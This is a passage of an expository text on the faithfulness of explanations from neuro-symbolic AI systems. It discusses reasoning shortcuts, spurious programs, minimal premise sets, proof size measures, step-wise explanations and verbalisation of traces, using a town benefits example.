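Marconato and colleagues point out in their review that the shortcut does no harm in a car that follows only this rule, but becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network. Their example is an ambulance with an extra rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency. Because the network reports pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance would then drive on when people are in the road. A formal proof that a vehicle always stops for pedestrians has the same weakness, since it shows only that the vehicle stops when the network outputs the symbol "pedestrian".

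### Counting the unintended meanings

The driving rule allows more than one shortcut. The road can be in four states: clear, with a pedestrian, with a red light, or with both. Suppose the network treats all pictures of the same state alike, so that it assigns each state one of the four possible pairs of symbol values. A clear road must get the pair "no pedestrian, no red light", because no other pair leads to "go". Each of the other three states can get any of the three pairs that lead to "stop":

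```
clear road         1 choice
pedestrian only    3 choices
red light only     3 choices
both               3 choices

1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
```

All 27 mappings give the right decision in every state, but only one is intended. One of the other 26 swaps the two symbols, and another outputs both a pedestrian and a red light whenever the car should stop.

In general, if M combinations of symbols lead to the same answer, that answer multiplies the number of possible mappings by M^M. If the rule also made the car stop for stop signs, seven combinations would lead to "stop", and the count would be 7^7 = 823,543. Training on more pictures would not rule out any of these mappings, because they all give the right answer on every possible picture. The count assumes that the network is flexible enough to learn any mapping, and it doesn't show how likely training is to produce each one.

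A rule prevents shortcuts if every combination of symbols gives a different answer. Most useful rules give the same answer for some combinations, because they are meant to reduce many situations to a few decisions.

Marra and colleagues describe a simple shortcut in a system that is given three images of handwritten digits and trained only on the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. The system can satisfy this rule by reading every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0, and its trace would still show correct arithmetic every time.

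### How often training produces a shortcut

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) tested how often this happens in practice, using three well-known methods for combining a network with rules. DeepProbLog calculates the probability of each answer from the probabilities of the concepts. The semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks instead penalise the network during training when its outputs break the rules.

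One task was to determine whether the number of 1s among three bits is odd or even, and the other was to add two handwritten digits. The training data included every combination of bits or digits. For each method, the researchers trained models until 30 fitted the answers almost perfectly, then checked what the symbols meant in those models. On the bits, all the models had learned a shortcut. On addition, the proportion with a shortcut was 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for the semantic loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks.

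The proportion fell to zero for every method and both tasks when the models had to process each bit or digit separately. A network that processes two digits together can swap them without changing the sum, which is impossible when it processes each digit on its own.

The same restriction would remove all 26 shortcuts from the driving example. If the red-light symbol could depend only on the traffic light, and the pedestrian symbol only on pedestrians, only the intended mapping would remain. But someone would first have to mark the traffic light and the pedestrians in each picture. The 2025 review notes that outlines of the objects in a scene are seldom available, and that software that draws them makes mistakes.

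Separate reading also fails when the training data have gaps. In another experiment, Marconato and colleagues trained models to add digits using only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The models got most of the sums right, with F1 scores between 85.1 and 99.3 out of 100, but misread almost every digit, scoring between 0.1 and 0.3.

Their most realistic test used pictures of real driving scenes, with 21 concepts and four possible actions. They used DeepProbLog because it guarantees that the chosen actions follow the rules. The entropy penalty in the table below discourages the network from using only a few of the available symbols.

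| Training | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Actions and entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Actions, concept labels and entropy penalty | 68.3 | 61.7 |

For some actions, the model trained without concept labels output the same combination of symbols whatever was in the scene. This is difficult to explain as ordinary misreading and suggests that the model learned a shortcut. A low concept score alone would not prove this, because street scenes are hard to read. The model with the best action score also identified concepts less accurately than either model trained with concept labels, so a developer who chose a model on action accuracy alone would get less reliable explanations.

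A more recent comparison found that systems reached right answers from wrong symbols on other tasks. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) compared systems trained for one task with general-purpose models that extracted the symbols without further training. One task was to identify a plant from a photograph of a leaf. The network had to describe the leaf's edge, shape and texture, and a decision tree from a forestry database then gave the species.

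On this leaf identification task, the best trained system was 31 percentage points more accurate than the best general-purpose model. Stein and colleagues examined leaves that Scallop, a trained system, identified correctly and Google's Gemini did not. They asked people to check Scallop's descriptions of these leaves, and counted only 16% of the cases as having the true symbols. People judged the description of the edge wrong in 58.8% of cases and the description of the shape wrong in 60%. They agreed about texture barely more than by chance, which suggests that people can't reliably judge texture from these photographs. On CLEVR, a set of questions about images of simple objects, Scallop had the true symbols in 14% of the cases it got right and Gemini got wrong.

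These percentages cover only cases where Gemini failed, and many of those images were ambiguous, so they don't measure how often Scallop used wrong symbols overall. But they show that its advantage in accuracy came mostly from something other than better descriptions.

### What concept labels and other remedies achieve

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, since they specify what each symbol should mean. On the driving data, they raised the score for concepts by 21 points and lowered the score for actions by about three. Some labels were poor. In many scenes, the concepts needed to conclude that the car could turn left were marked "absent", and every version of DeepProbLog learned to predict them as absent.

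Labels also do not rule out shortcuts unless they cover enough cases. A flexible network can fit the labelled combinations of concepts and still get the others wrong. Twenty-one true-or-false concepts have 2^21 combinations, or about two million, which is too many to label an example of each. Marconato and colleagues mention in their review that a large general-purpose model could supply the labels cheaply, but such models sometimes get even basic concepts wrong.

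In the experiment with 16 pairs of digits, labelling some of the digits left DeepProbLog's concept score at 0.1. Adding the entropy penalty raised it to 88.0, and also requiring the network to keep enough information to redraw the image raised it to 96.2. With the semantic loss, no combination of these measures raised the score above 61.5.

Giving the network a second task can work very well. Marconato and colleagues trained models on a few pairs of digits to give the sum, the product or both. Models that learned only the sum scored about zero on the digits, and those that learned only the product scored between 37.6 and 78.1. Models that learned both scored at least 98.3, because the sum and product together identify the digits. For example, two numbers with a sum of 9 and a product of 20 can only be 4 and 5. But a second task helps only if it distinguishes between meanings that the first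 does not, and such a task may be hard to find for a driving system or a benefits office.

Developers can also try to detect shortcuts. Some tools estimate, before training, how many shortcuts a set of rules allows. Developers can then train several networks on the same task and compare their symbols. If the networks agree on when to stop but disagree about which scenes contain pedestrians, the training has not determined what "pedestrian" means. Agreement on the symbols is weaker evidence that they have their intended meanings, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

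The 2025 review describes a method called bears that uses this disagreement to warn the user. It trains a group of networks to differ where the rules allow it and averages their outputs. Ordinary systems tend to be very confident about all their symbols. In the driving example, bears would ideally have high confidence about green lights and low confidence about pedestrians and red lights. This would show a reader which symbols to distrust, though it would not correct them.

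### Modules and their names

In the systems above, the rules are symbolic and only the perception is neural. Neural module networks take the mixture further. For each question, the system assembles small neural networks called modules according to a plan. To check whether a photograph contains three black dogs, the plan might be:

```
count( filter[black]( find[dogs]( photograph ) ) ) = 3
```

Although the plan looks like a program and each module's output looks like an entry in an execution log, the modules are networks that developers often train only on final answers, so they may not do what their names suggest. The "find" module might pick out only the black dogs, leaving nothing for "filter" to remove, or "count" might compute most of the answer from information that the other modules pass on.

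In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) checked the modules' outputs on questions about photographs and about paragraphs of text. The systems were accurate, but the outputs often did not match the modules' names, so the plan was not a faithful explanation of how the systems reached their answers. Training the modules on correct intermediate outputs, and choosing module designs that left less room for unintended behaviour, made them much more faithful with little loss of accuracy.

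### From a sentence to a program

A network can also supply the program. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023), a language model translates the question into a chain of steps that combines ordinary language with code. An interpreter or solver then runs the code, and its result is the answer. The language model plays no part after the translation, so unlike some of the agents in the previous section, it cannot ignore the result.

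In Logic-LM, a system by Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), a language model writes the facts, rules and question in formal logical notation, and a solver works out what follows. If the solver cannot process the notation, the system returns the error message to the model, which tries again.

In both systems, the second stage is faithful because the answer comes from running the code or formulas shown. But the record does not explain why the model translated the question as it did, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their first stage remains opaque. Suppose Northfield's regulation grants the allowance to residents who "earn less than €1,500 or receive a pension and rent their home". A model could translate the conditions in two ways:

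```
Reading 1:  (earns under the limit OR has a pension) AND rents
Reading 2:  earns under the limit OR (has a pension AND rents)
```

Both formulas are correct logical notation, so neither would cause an error message. Mara rents her home and earns €1,200, so she qualifies under both. A homeowner with the same income qualifies only under Reading 2. The trace would contain the formula the model chose but would not show that the regulation had another reading.

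*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* proposes that language models draft formal versions of regulations and symbolic methods then check the drafts. These methods can find rules that contradict one another, but they would miss the problem here because each reading is consistent on its own. Somebody who knows what the council intended has to choose the correct one. The paper treats reliable translation of regulations as an unsolved problem.

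### Right answers from wrong programs

People often judge a translation by whether it gives the right answer. This is risky, because a wrong program can give the right answer by coincidence. Researchers call it a spurious program. Take Mara's three-month claim again, with incomes of €1,200, €1,600 and €1,300. If an official asks in how many months she earned less than the limit, the answer is 2, and all of these programs return it:

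```
A   count the months with income below the limit        -> 2
B   count the months with income below her average      -> 2
C   subtract 1 from the number of months                -> 2
```

Only program A answers the question. Program B compares each month with Mara's average income of €1,367. Its log would be accurate at every step, and a dynamic slice would show that the answer depended on her actual earnings. The official could expose the error by running the programs on a case with a different answer. If Mara had earned €1,400 in February, A would return 3, B would return 1 and C would return 2.

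Spurious programs are the counterpart of reasoning shortcuts, in which the program is right but the symbols are wrong. In both cases, a system can reach the right answer in several ways, and the answer alone doesn't show which one it used. A spurious program is easier to catch because it is written down. An official who reads program B will see the word "average", whereas nobody can look up what "red light" stands for inside a network. But someone still has to compare the program with the request, which takes longer as programs grow.

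Stein and colleagues measured a related problem in text using CLUTRR, a task in which a system reads a short story about a family and works out how two of the people are related. Either a general-purpose language model or a network trained for the task extracts the relationships stated in the story, and a symbolic program combines them. The best general-purpose model was 39 points more accurate than the best trained system.

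They also found that Scallop had not extracted the true relationships in any of the stories where it was right and Gemini was wrong. In one story, Scallop invented the fact that Benjamin is Timothy's son, and the program used this to reach the right answer. Gemini had extracted the relationships correctly, but the program had no rule for combining them and could not answer. Scoring only the answers would have ranked Scallop's incorrect extraction above Gemini's correct one.

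The models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably extract relationships more accurately. Better extraction would not remove the incentive Stein and colleagues identify. When a network is trained on answers and the program has gaps, a false fact may be the only way to reach the right answer, and training then rewards the network for supplying it.

### Finding and correcting a symbol

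People who favour these systems can fairly reply that a readable symbol is still much better than none. Marra and colleagues argue that a trace lets people see which symbols a prediction came from, correct the wrong ones, and use the corrections to train the network. If a caseworker sees "income = 1,200" beside a payslip for €4,200, she can change the number and run the rules again, which she couldn't do if a single network had gone straight from the scan to the decision.

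Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, gives this as the main reason for building such systems. His example is an AI agent that handles refund requests. The refund amount appears as a separate, readable value before the agent acts, so a person can check and change it. Because the later steps use that value, the change is certain to carry through to them. Yang accepts that an opaque network may still produce the value, and he argues for this design without testing it.

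The argument is strong when a person can compare the symbol with its source, as with a payslip, but weaker when people cannot judge the symbol themselves, as with the texture of the leaves. If the system has learned a shortcut, a partial correction can also make the decision worse. In the driving example, the car stops for a pedestrian, but the trace gives a red light as the reason. If a supervisor notices that the light is green and changes "red light" to false, the rule now makes the car go, because the network had also reported that there was no pedestrian.

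The supervisor's correction was accurate but dangerous, because the false symbol had caused a stop that a missing symbol should have caused. The trace listed only the reasons for stopping, so it left out the missing symbol. The supervisor would have had a better chance of noticing this if the system had displayed all the concepts, including those the network had marked false.

### Marking what is guaranteed

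*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, a paper on quality-control software for drug manufacturing, suggests a way to make these differences visible. When something goes wrong in production, a language model classifies the problem as minor, major or critical, and critical problems require a report to the regulator. The surrounding software can guarantee that the model classified the problem at the right stage, that it answered with one of the three permitted words, and that any problem classified as critical led to a report, but it cannot guarantee that a problem classified as minor really was minor.

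An auditor therefore needs records of different quality: the symbolic trace of the process, the language model's account of its judgement, and the results of the automatic checks. The paper proposes combining them in a single explanation that marks which parts the structure of the system guarantees and which are only the best available estimate. It presents this as a direction for research and has not built or tested it. For Mara, a marked proof tree might look like this:

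```
Grant the allowance to Mara          GUARANTEED to follow from R1
|-- Mara is resident                 COPIED from the residents' register
|-- Mara earns under the limit       GUARANTEED to follow from R2
    |-- Mara earns 1,200 a month     ESTIMATE by a network, from payslip
    |-- The limit is 1,500 a month   COPIED from the town regulation

R1: ESTIMATE by a language model, translated from the regulation
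R2: written by a programmer
```

A caseworker would know from the marks where to look first, but a hurried reader could misunderstand them. "Guaranteed" in the top line means only that the conclusion follows from the lines below it and from R1. Since one of those lines and R1 are estimates, the decision to pay Mara is an estimate too. A safer design would give the conclusion the weakest mark found among the lines and rules it depends on.

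Adding probabilities to a trace would help if they were reliable. If a network reads each payslip correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it reads three payslips correctly is 0.97³, or about 91%. The 97% would have to come from tests on payslips that people had also read, because a network's own confidence is a poor guide to whether it uses a symbol as intended. A driving system that had learned to report pedestrians as red lights could mark "red light" as an estimate with 99% confidence, and readers could not detect the shortcut from that figure.

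## Shortening a trace without making it false

Marks like these help a caseworker decide what to check, but they make the trace slightly longer, and many traces, such as Soufflé's proof trees, are already too long to read. Someone has to cut most of such a trace before anyone can use it, and if they cut by eye, they could easily remove a step that the conclusion needs. Logicians have developed methods of cutting with guarantees about what stays true, though some of these guarantees are narrower than a reader would expect.

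### Minimal premise sets

A minimal premise set is a set of facts and rules from which a conclusion follows but would no longer follow if any member were removed. Researchers in many fields have studied the idea under different names (Peñaloza, 2020, *Axiom Pinpointing*). Those who work on large knowledge bases usually call it a "justification", which is an unfortunate name because the set contains no reasons for accepting its rules.

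Suppose Northfield also pays older residents whatever their income, and its system holds eight statements:

```
1   Mara is resident
2   Mara earns 1,200 a month
3   The limit is 1,500 a month
4   Mara is 70
5   Mara lives on Canal Street
R1  IF resident AND earns under the limit THEN grant
R2  IF income is less than the limit THEN earns under the limit
R3  IF resident AND aged 67 or over THEN grant
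```

Two minimal premise sets, {1, 2, 3, R1, R2} and {1, 4, R3}, support granting Mara the allowance, and neither includes her address. The larger set is still minimal because if any item is removed, the rest no longer support the conclusion.

A simple procedure finds one such set by removing each statement in turn, running the rule engine without it, and putting it back only if the conclusion no longer follows. Working down the list, it keeps 1, because both rules require Mara to be resident. It discards 2 and 3, because she still qualifies by age. It then has to keep 4 and R3 but can discard 5, R1 and R2, which leaves the set about her age. Working up the list from R3 would have produced the set about her income.

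The order of the list is arbitrary, so this kind of shortening can make an explanation unfaithful. If the engine had granted the allowance through R1 and the procedure returned the set about age, Mara would receive a valid argument that played no part in the decision. A developer can avoid this by running the procedure only on statements that appear in the trace.

Peñaloza also describes reasoners modified to record the statements they use. To find every minimal premise set, such a reasoner must keep searching after it reaches the conclusion, and it loses important optimisations that make ordinary reasoners fast.

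The simple procedure runs the engine once for each statement. That is quick for eight statements, but Peñaloza notes that knowledge bases with tens of thousands are now common. Finding a set with as few members as possible is harder still. Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues (2020) point out in *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments* that deciding whether there is one with at most n members is NP-complete even in a fairly simple logic. Nobody knows a method that solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

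Listing all the minimal premise sets can be impractical. Peñaloza illustrates this with a graph in which the statements are links and the conclusion is that a route leads from one node to another. Each minimal premise set is then a path that visits no node twice. If the route has n stages with two alternatives at each, there are 2^n paths, so thirty stages give over a billion. In some logics, finding all the sets can take a very long time even when there are few of them.

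A reader may not need a list of all the minimal premise sets for a conclusion. *Union and Intersection of all Justifications* (2021) presents ways to compute two summaries of these sets without listing them first. The intersection holds the statements that every set contains, and the union holds those that at least one contains. For Mara, the intersection is just her residence, and the union is everything except her address. She could learn that she would lose the allowance if she moved away, and that her income and age also have some bearing on it. A perturbation test that removed one statement at a time would find only the intersection, because the conclusion still follows when any other statement is removed.

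All of this assumes that adding a statement never cancels a conclusion. Northfield's exclusion of homeowners breaks that assumption. Suppose another low-income resident owns a home. Her full record does not support a grant, but a smaller set of statements that omits her property register entry does. Anyone who saw only the smaller set would find a correct argument for a payment that the rules forbid.

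### Small proofs

A minimal premise set gives the reader the premises and the conclusion but none of the reasoning between them. Borgwardt (2026), in *Explaining Description Logic Reasoning*, considers this often sufficient, but not for complex reasoning or for novices. In one comparison Borgwardt presents, the sets averaged 10.7 statements and had as many as 25. A reader given ten statements in no particular order has to work out which to combine first.

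Most research on this problem concerns description logics, a family of logics for stating how categories relate, as in "every subtenant is a tenant". Alrabbaa and colleagues treat a proof as a network of inference steps, each linking some premises to one conclusion. In their framework, a minimal premise set is a proof that goes from the premises to the final conclusion in one step. Other proofs include intermediate conclusions. There are usually many possible proofs, so a program can search for the best one.

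What counts as best depends on the measure. Suppose Northfield has one income limit for residents and another for everybody else, and it treats anyone on the register as resident. The proof for Mara then uses her residence twice:

```
Grant the allowance to Mara
|-- Mara is resident
|   |-- Mara is on the register
|-- Mara earns under her limit
    |-- Mara earns 1,200 a month
    |-- Mara's limit is 1,500 a month
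        |-- Mara is resident
            |-- Mara is on the register
```

For simplicity, the tree leaves out the rules and the counts below cover only the statements shown. The size of a proof is the number of different statements in it, which here is 6. Tree size counts a statement again each time it appears, which gives 8. Depth is the number of steps on the longest route from a fact to the conclusion, which is 4. Programs can calculate tree size and depth from the bottom up:

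```
tree size:  a given fact = 1
            a conclusion = 1 + the sum of its premises' tree sizes

depth:      a given fact = 0
            a conclusion = 1 + the largest of its premises' depths
```

In *Finding Good Proofs for Description Logic Entailments Using Recursive Quality Measures* (2021), Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues consider a proof's depth important because it reflects how much of the proof tree a person or program must keep in memory at once while checking it. Tree size is a suitable measure for software that displays proofs as trees, because the reader sees every repetition.

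These measures also differ in how hard they are to optimise. Finding a proof with the smallest tree size or depth takes manageable time if the list of possible inference steps is not too long. The method resembles Dijkstra's algorithm for finding the shortest route on a map. It starts from the given facts and always continues from the statement with the smallest proof so far, by the chosen measure. Once it has reached all the premises of an inference step, it combines their best proofs into a proof of the step's conclusion, and keeps the new proof if it is smaller than any earlier proof of that conclusion.

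Minimising plain size, by contrast, is NP-complete. The shortest proof of one premise may not be the best choice if a longer one shares statements with the proof of another premise. A program therefore has to consider combinations of proofs instead of choosing a proof for each premise separately.

The easier measure may be good enough in practice. In their earlier paper, Alrabbaa and colleagues compared the two measures on 1,573 reasoning tasks from realistic knowledge bases. The proof with the smallest tree size was always the smallest proof, written out as a tree.

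Some conclusions have no short proof under a given set of inference rules. The 2021 paper constructs an example in a richer description logic where the knowledge base grows only moderately with a number q, but every proof is more than 2^q steps deep. For q = 20, that is over a million steps, so even the best-chosen proof would be too long for a person to read.

A program can still shorten such a proof by taking bigger steps. Alrabbaa and colleagues tried this with a technique called forgetting, which removes one term at a time from the premises while keeping everything they imply about the remaining terms. From "every subtenant is a tenant" and "every tenant is a resident", forgetting "tenant" leaves "every subtenant is a resident". Each removal becomes a stage of the proof.

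Most of the resulting proofs were about as small as those from ELK, a standard reasoner, or smaller. But ELK uses only a handful of inference rules, which a reader can learn. The proofs made with one forgetting tool, LETHE, used 362 different patterns of inference. Those made with another, FAME, used 281, even though FAME produced no proof for 656 of the tasks. Alrabbaa and colleagues examined individual proofs and found ELK's simple rules clearly easier to follow. They concluded that size is not enough to judge how difficult a proof is.

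### One simple inference at a time

A proof explains a single conclusion, but some systems, such as a program that draws up a staff rota, produce many at once. Drawing up a rota is a constraint satisfaction problem, which consists of variables, the values each may take, and constraints on how those values can be combined. A program called a solver looks for values that satisfy all the constraints. It may use the constraints in any combination and order, so its steps can be very hard to follow.

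In *A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems*, Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns (2020) developed a way to present a solution as a series of simple inferences. They worked with logic grid puzzles, in which the player uses clues to work out, for example, which pasta and sauce each person ordered. The hardest puzzle they came across, which was about pasta, came from someone who had got stuck on it and wondered whether it was correct.

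Each step in the series consists of known facts, constraints, and the new facts that follow from them. Later steps can use the new facts. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal must each work one day at Northfield's benefits office, which needs one of them each day from Monday to Wednesday. Ana can't work on Monday, and Ben can't work on Monday or Tuesday.

```
Step 1   Ben can't work Monday or Tuesday             -> Ben works Wednesday
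Step 2   Ben works Wednesday, Ana can't work Monday   -> Ana works Tuesday
Step 3   Ana works Tuesday, Ben works Wednesday       -> Cal works Monday
```

Explaining Ana's Tuesday on its own would involve everybody's restrictions at once. After step 1, it takes one earlier result and one restriction.

To find a step, the method assumes the opposite of a fact and looks for a minimal set of known facts and constraints that this assumption contradicts. For example, assuming that Ben does not work on Wednesday contradicts his two restrictions combined with the requirement that he work one day. Those three constraints form a minimal premise set for "Ben works Wednesday". The method gives each possible step a score meant to reflect how difficult it is for a person, and chooses the step with the lowest score. It then adds the new fact to the known facts and looks for the next step.

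Some steps were still hard for people to understand, even though the method had already made them as simple as it could. Bogaerts and colleagues therefore added a way to zoom in on a step. It assumes that the new fact is false and shows the user, in further small steps, how that leads to a contradiction. Mathematicians and puzzle solvers often reason this way too.

Like the explanations that start from a finished answer set, the series is a new derivation, not a record of what the solver did, so the method works however the solver works internally. This is enough for an employee who wants to know why she has to work on Tuesday, or for a manager looking for a mistaken constraint, but not for someone looking for a fault in the solver. When a solver also has to guess, the method explains the inferences that follow from a given set of guesses, but not how the solver chose them.

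The cost function is the weak point of the method, because somebody has to decide what people find difficult. Counting facts and constraints, an obvious choice, can rank explanations wrongly. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne and colleagues, 2025) gives a Sudoku example with two explanations of why a cell must contain a 6. One uses four facts and three constraints. The other uses eight facts and one constraint, and is easier to understand even though it is longer.

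Giving constraints more weight than facts can correct this:

```
cost = (weight of a fact × facts) + (weight of a constraint × constraints)

weights 1 and 1:   4 + 3 = 7      and   8 + 1 = 9
weights 1 and 5:   4 + 15 = 19    and   8 + 5 = 13
```

The program selects the harder explanation when facts and constraints have equal weights, and the easier one once a constraint weighs more than two facts.

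Foschini and colleagues have a program learn the weights from the user. It shows two explanations, the user picks one, and the program adjusts each weight in proportion to the difference between them:

```
new weight = old weight + rate × (amount in rejected − amount in preferred)
```

If both weights start at 1, the rate is 0.2 and the user picks the easier Sudoku explanation, the weight of a fact falls to 1 + 0.2 × (4 − 8) = 0.2. The weight of a constraint rises to 1 + 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 1.4. The easier explanation then has a weighted total of 3.0 and the harder one 5.0.

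The actual system also rescales the counts and tries to choose informative pairs, because many of the pairs from a standard method were too similar or had an obvious winner. Foschini and colleagues report that their version led to better explanations than the standard method, both with simulated users and with real people solving Sudokus. Two users may get different explanations for the same cell. This is fairly safe because the program chooses only among logically correct explanations, whatever the user prefers.

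### Removing and clustering details

The methods so far select from the rules and facts that a system holds. Abstraction changes the rules themselves. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, apply it to answer set programs, in which a solver looks for sets of statements that the rules support. Their example is a program that decides whether a flower has a scent:

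```
needs water  <-  lives in water
needs water  <-  lives in mud
has a scent  <-  spiky leaves AND needs water AND head larger than leaf
```

The user first chooses a set of cases to explain. Here it contains three flowers:

| Flower | Leaves | Habitat | Head | Scent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spiky | water | larger than leaf | yes |
| 2 | spiky | mud | smaller than leaf | no |
| 3 | spiky | sand | larger than leaf | no |

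All three flowers have spiky leaves, so this detail does not help to tell them apart, and removal deletes it. Living in water and living in mud have the same effect, so clustering merges them into one condition. The new program is shorter:

```
needs water  <-  lives in water or mud
has a scent  <-  needs water AND head larger than leaf
```

An explanation tool such as xclingo can then build its tree from the new rules. For flower 1, the tree shows a large head and a need for water, because the flower lives in water or mud. The tree no longer includes the spiky leaves.

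Saribatur and colleagues accept an abstraction only if it satisfies an equation for every case F in the chosen set:

```
m(AS(P ∪ F)) = AS(m(P) ∪ m(F))
```

P is the original program, F is the set of facts for one case, AS stands for the answer sets, and m is the operation that removes and clusters details. On the left, the solver runs the full program and m then shortens the result. On the right, m shortens the program and the facts before the solver runs them. For flower 1, both sides contain "lives in water or mud", "head larger than leaf", "needs water" and "has a scent".

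The equation applies only to the chosen cases. A fourth flower might have smooth leaves, live in water and have a large head. The shortened program would conclude that this flower has a scent, although the full program would not. A reader who learned the shortened rule would make the same mistake, even though the explanation of flower 1 met the formal standard. Clustering does not cause this error in this example, because the original program treats water and mud alike for any flower.

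The danger is greater when people use an explanation to make plans. If Northfield used last year's successful and unsuccessful claimants as its cases, and all of them lived in the town, removal would delete the residence condition. Mara would read that she receives the allowance because she earns less than €1,500, and she might move to the next town expecting to keep it. Northfield could reduce the risk by listing the conditions it left out because everyone in the set met them, though this would make the explanation longer.

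### Whether abstraction helps readers

Saribatur and colleagues tested their method with volunteers recruited online. They wrote three small programs about flowers, mushrooms and cacti, each with six attributes and a neutral label such as "slow growth". For each program, participants saw two positive examples with explanations, then classified six new cases without explanations. Each participant saw explanations that were either complete, clustered, stripped of some details, or both clustered and stripped of some details.

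Each p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the type of explanation had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

| Measure | All four groups | Significant differences between pairs of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | p = 0.049 | clustering vs full (0.009), both changes vs full (0.016) |
| Answer time | p = 0.001 | both changes vs full (0.018), both changes vs clustering (0.017) |
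| Confidence | p = 0.19 | none |

Participants who saw clustered explanations classified the new cases more accurately than those who saw full ones. They did not report significantly more confidence, and the groups rated the explanations as about equally useful. Asking people which explanation they prefer would therefore not have revealed the improvement.

Saribatur and colleagues say that removal made people faster, but their evidence for this is indirect. The group given both removal and clustering was faster than the group given clustering alone, which suggests that removal helps once the details are clustered. They found that removal alone was not significantly faster than full explanations. Either removal does little by itself, or the group that tested it was too small to show the effect.

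That group had only 15 people. The groups with full and with clustered explanations had 19 each, and the group with both changes had 44, because random assignment was uneven. These add up to 97, although Saribatur and colleagues report a final sample of 99. The discrepancy is too small to matter much, but the accuracy result is fragile anyway. The overall p-value is barely below 0.05, and the pairwise p-values appear to be uncorrected for multiple comparisons. With six possible pairs, a strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.008, and neither difference in accuracy meets that.

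Besides simplifying the trace, clustering may have improved participants' accuracy by adding information to it. A full trace for a flower that lives in water lists only water. The clustered version lists "water or mud", so the reader learns that mud would have led to the same result. A trace of one run normally doesn't show how the program treats other flowers, which participants needed to know to classify new cases.

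The experiment could not measure the harm that removing details can do. Saribatur and colleagues chose which details to remove by looking at all the cases in each domain, including the test cases. So no participant saw a case like the flower with smooth leaves, where the shortened rule would have given the wrong answer.

Such cases will occur in real use. A town that shortened its explanations could run both the full and the shortened program on each new claim and show the full trace whenever their results differed. This would protect a new claimant who lives outside Northfield, but not Mara, who was a resident when she read her explanation and moved away a month later.

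## Putting a trace into words

A shortened proof is still in formal notation, which few claimants or caseworkers can read. Verbalisation, the rewriting of a formal trace in ordinary language, involves choosing which steps to mention, ordering them, naming the symbols, and writing the sentences. *Transforming Business Rules Into Natural Language Text*, an early project on the rules of online marketplaces, raised similar questions about which concepts a text must mention, how to express them in words, and which rules to group together to avoid repetition. Formal selection methods help with choosing steps, but mistakes in the other three tasks can still turn a faithful trace into an unfaithful text.

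### One trade, two texts

Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Enterprise Knowledge Graphs with Large Language Models and Ontological Reasoning*, give a short example from finance. Their rule engine, Vadalog, works forward from stored facts and records which facts led to each conclusion. A trader called EGTech buys 0.3 units of an asset at $124 a unit and later sells them at $147. Slightly simplified, the trace has three steps:

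```
1  Open(EGTech, 0.3, 1), market not closed at 1
       -> Accepted(EGTech, 0.3, 1)
2  Price(124, 1), Accepted(EGTech, 0.3, 1)
       -> Position(EGTech, 0.3, 37.2, 1)        0.3 × 124 = 37.2
3  Price(147, 9), Close(EGTech, 9), Position(EGTech, 0.3, 37.2, 1)
       -> Return(EGTech, 6.9)                   0.3 × 147 − 37.2 = 6.9
```

The second conclusion doesn't show which number is the size of the trade, which is its value and which is the time. Templates and language models both need a glossary, written by someone who knows the system, with entries such as "Position(x, y, k, t): x holds y units, bought for k dollars at time t".

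A template is a sentence with gaps, which a program fills from the trace. With one template for each rule, the text might be:

> The market was open at time 1, so it accepted EGTech's order for 0.3 units. The order cost $37.20, at $124 a unit. EGTech sold at time 9 for $147 a unit and made a profit of $6.90.

The text is stiff, but it contains every step and a reader can check the arithmetic. The rule needs a second template for losses, because if the price had fallen to $100, the third template would produce "a profit of $-7.20". The words "because it was open" also do not show that the engine inferred this from finding no record of a closure at time 1.

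A language model given the same trace might write this (the example is invented):

> EGTech bought while the price was low and made a profit of $6.90 when it rose to $147.

The new text reads better, but nothing in the trace shows that $124 was a low price. The text also omits the check that the market was open, as well as the purchase price and the size of the trade, which readers would need to work out the profit.

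Baldazzi and colleagues combine the two methods. A program uses the glossary to put the rules and the recorded steps into plain but clumsy sentences, and a language model, Llama 2-70B, rewrites them more fluently. *A Map–Summarize Framework for Answer Set Verbalization* (Alviano, Capalbo and Piccolo, 2026) does something similar for answer sets. Templates or a model first phrase each statement separately, and a model then joins the phrases, mainly to make them fluent. Developers can find errors more easily because they can compare the final text with the sentences that went into it, but the model can still drop a sentence when it joins them.

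### What models leave out

Several of the same researchers later developed a method that doesn't need a language model to produce the text. *Template-based Explainable Inference over High-Stakes Financial Knowledge Graphs* (Colombo, Baldazzi and colleagues, 2024) applies it to financial rules encoded by the Bank of Italy. The program analyses the rules before any case arrives and finds a finite set of patterns in which the rules can combine. It builds explanations from these patterns, so related steps appear together instead of as a list of separate rules.

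Colombo and colleagues say that their explanations are guaranteed to be correct and complete, while texts from language models "may suffer from critical omissions". They also consider their texts comparable in quality to a model's. A bank may also prefer the method because it doesn't have to send confidential data to an outside company. But the guarantee is only that the text matches the rules, which could themselves be wrong.

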